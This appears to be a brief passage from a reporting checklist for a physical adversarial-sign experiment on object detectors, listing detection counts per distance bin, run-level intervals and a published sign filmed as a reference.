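- the number of frames and detections in each distance bin, for the adversarial sign, the clean sign and any plain stickers
- the number of runs and days, with an interval that treats runs, not frames, as the trials
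- the result for one published adversarial sign, printed and filmed in the same session
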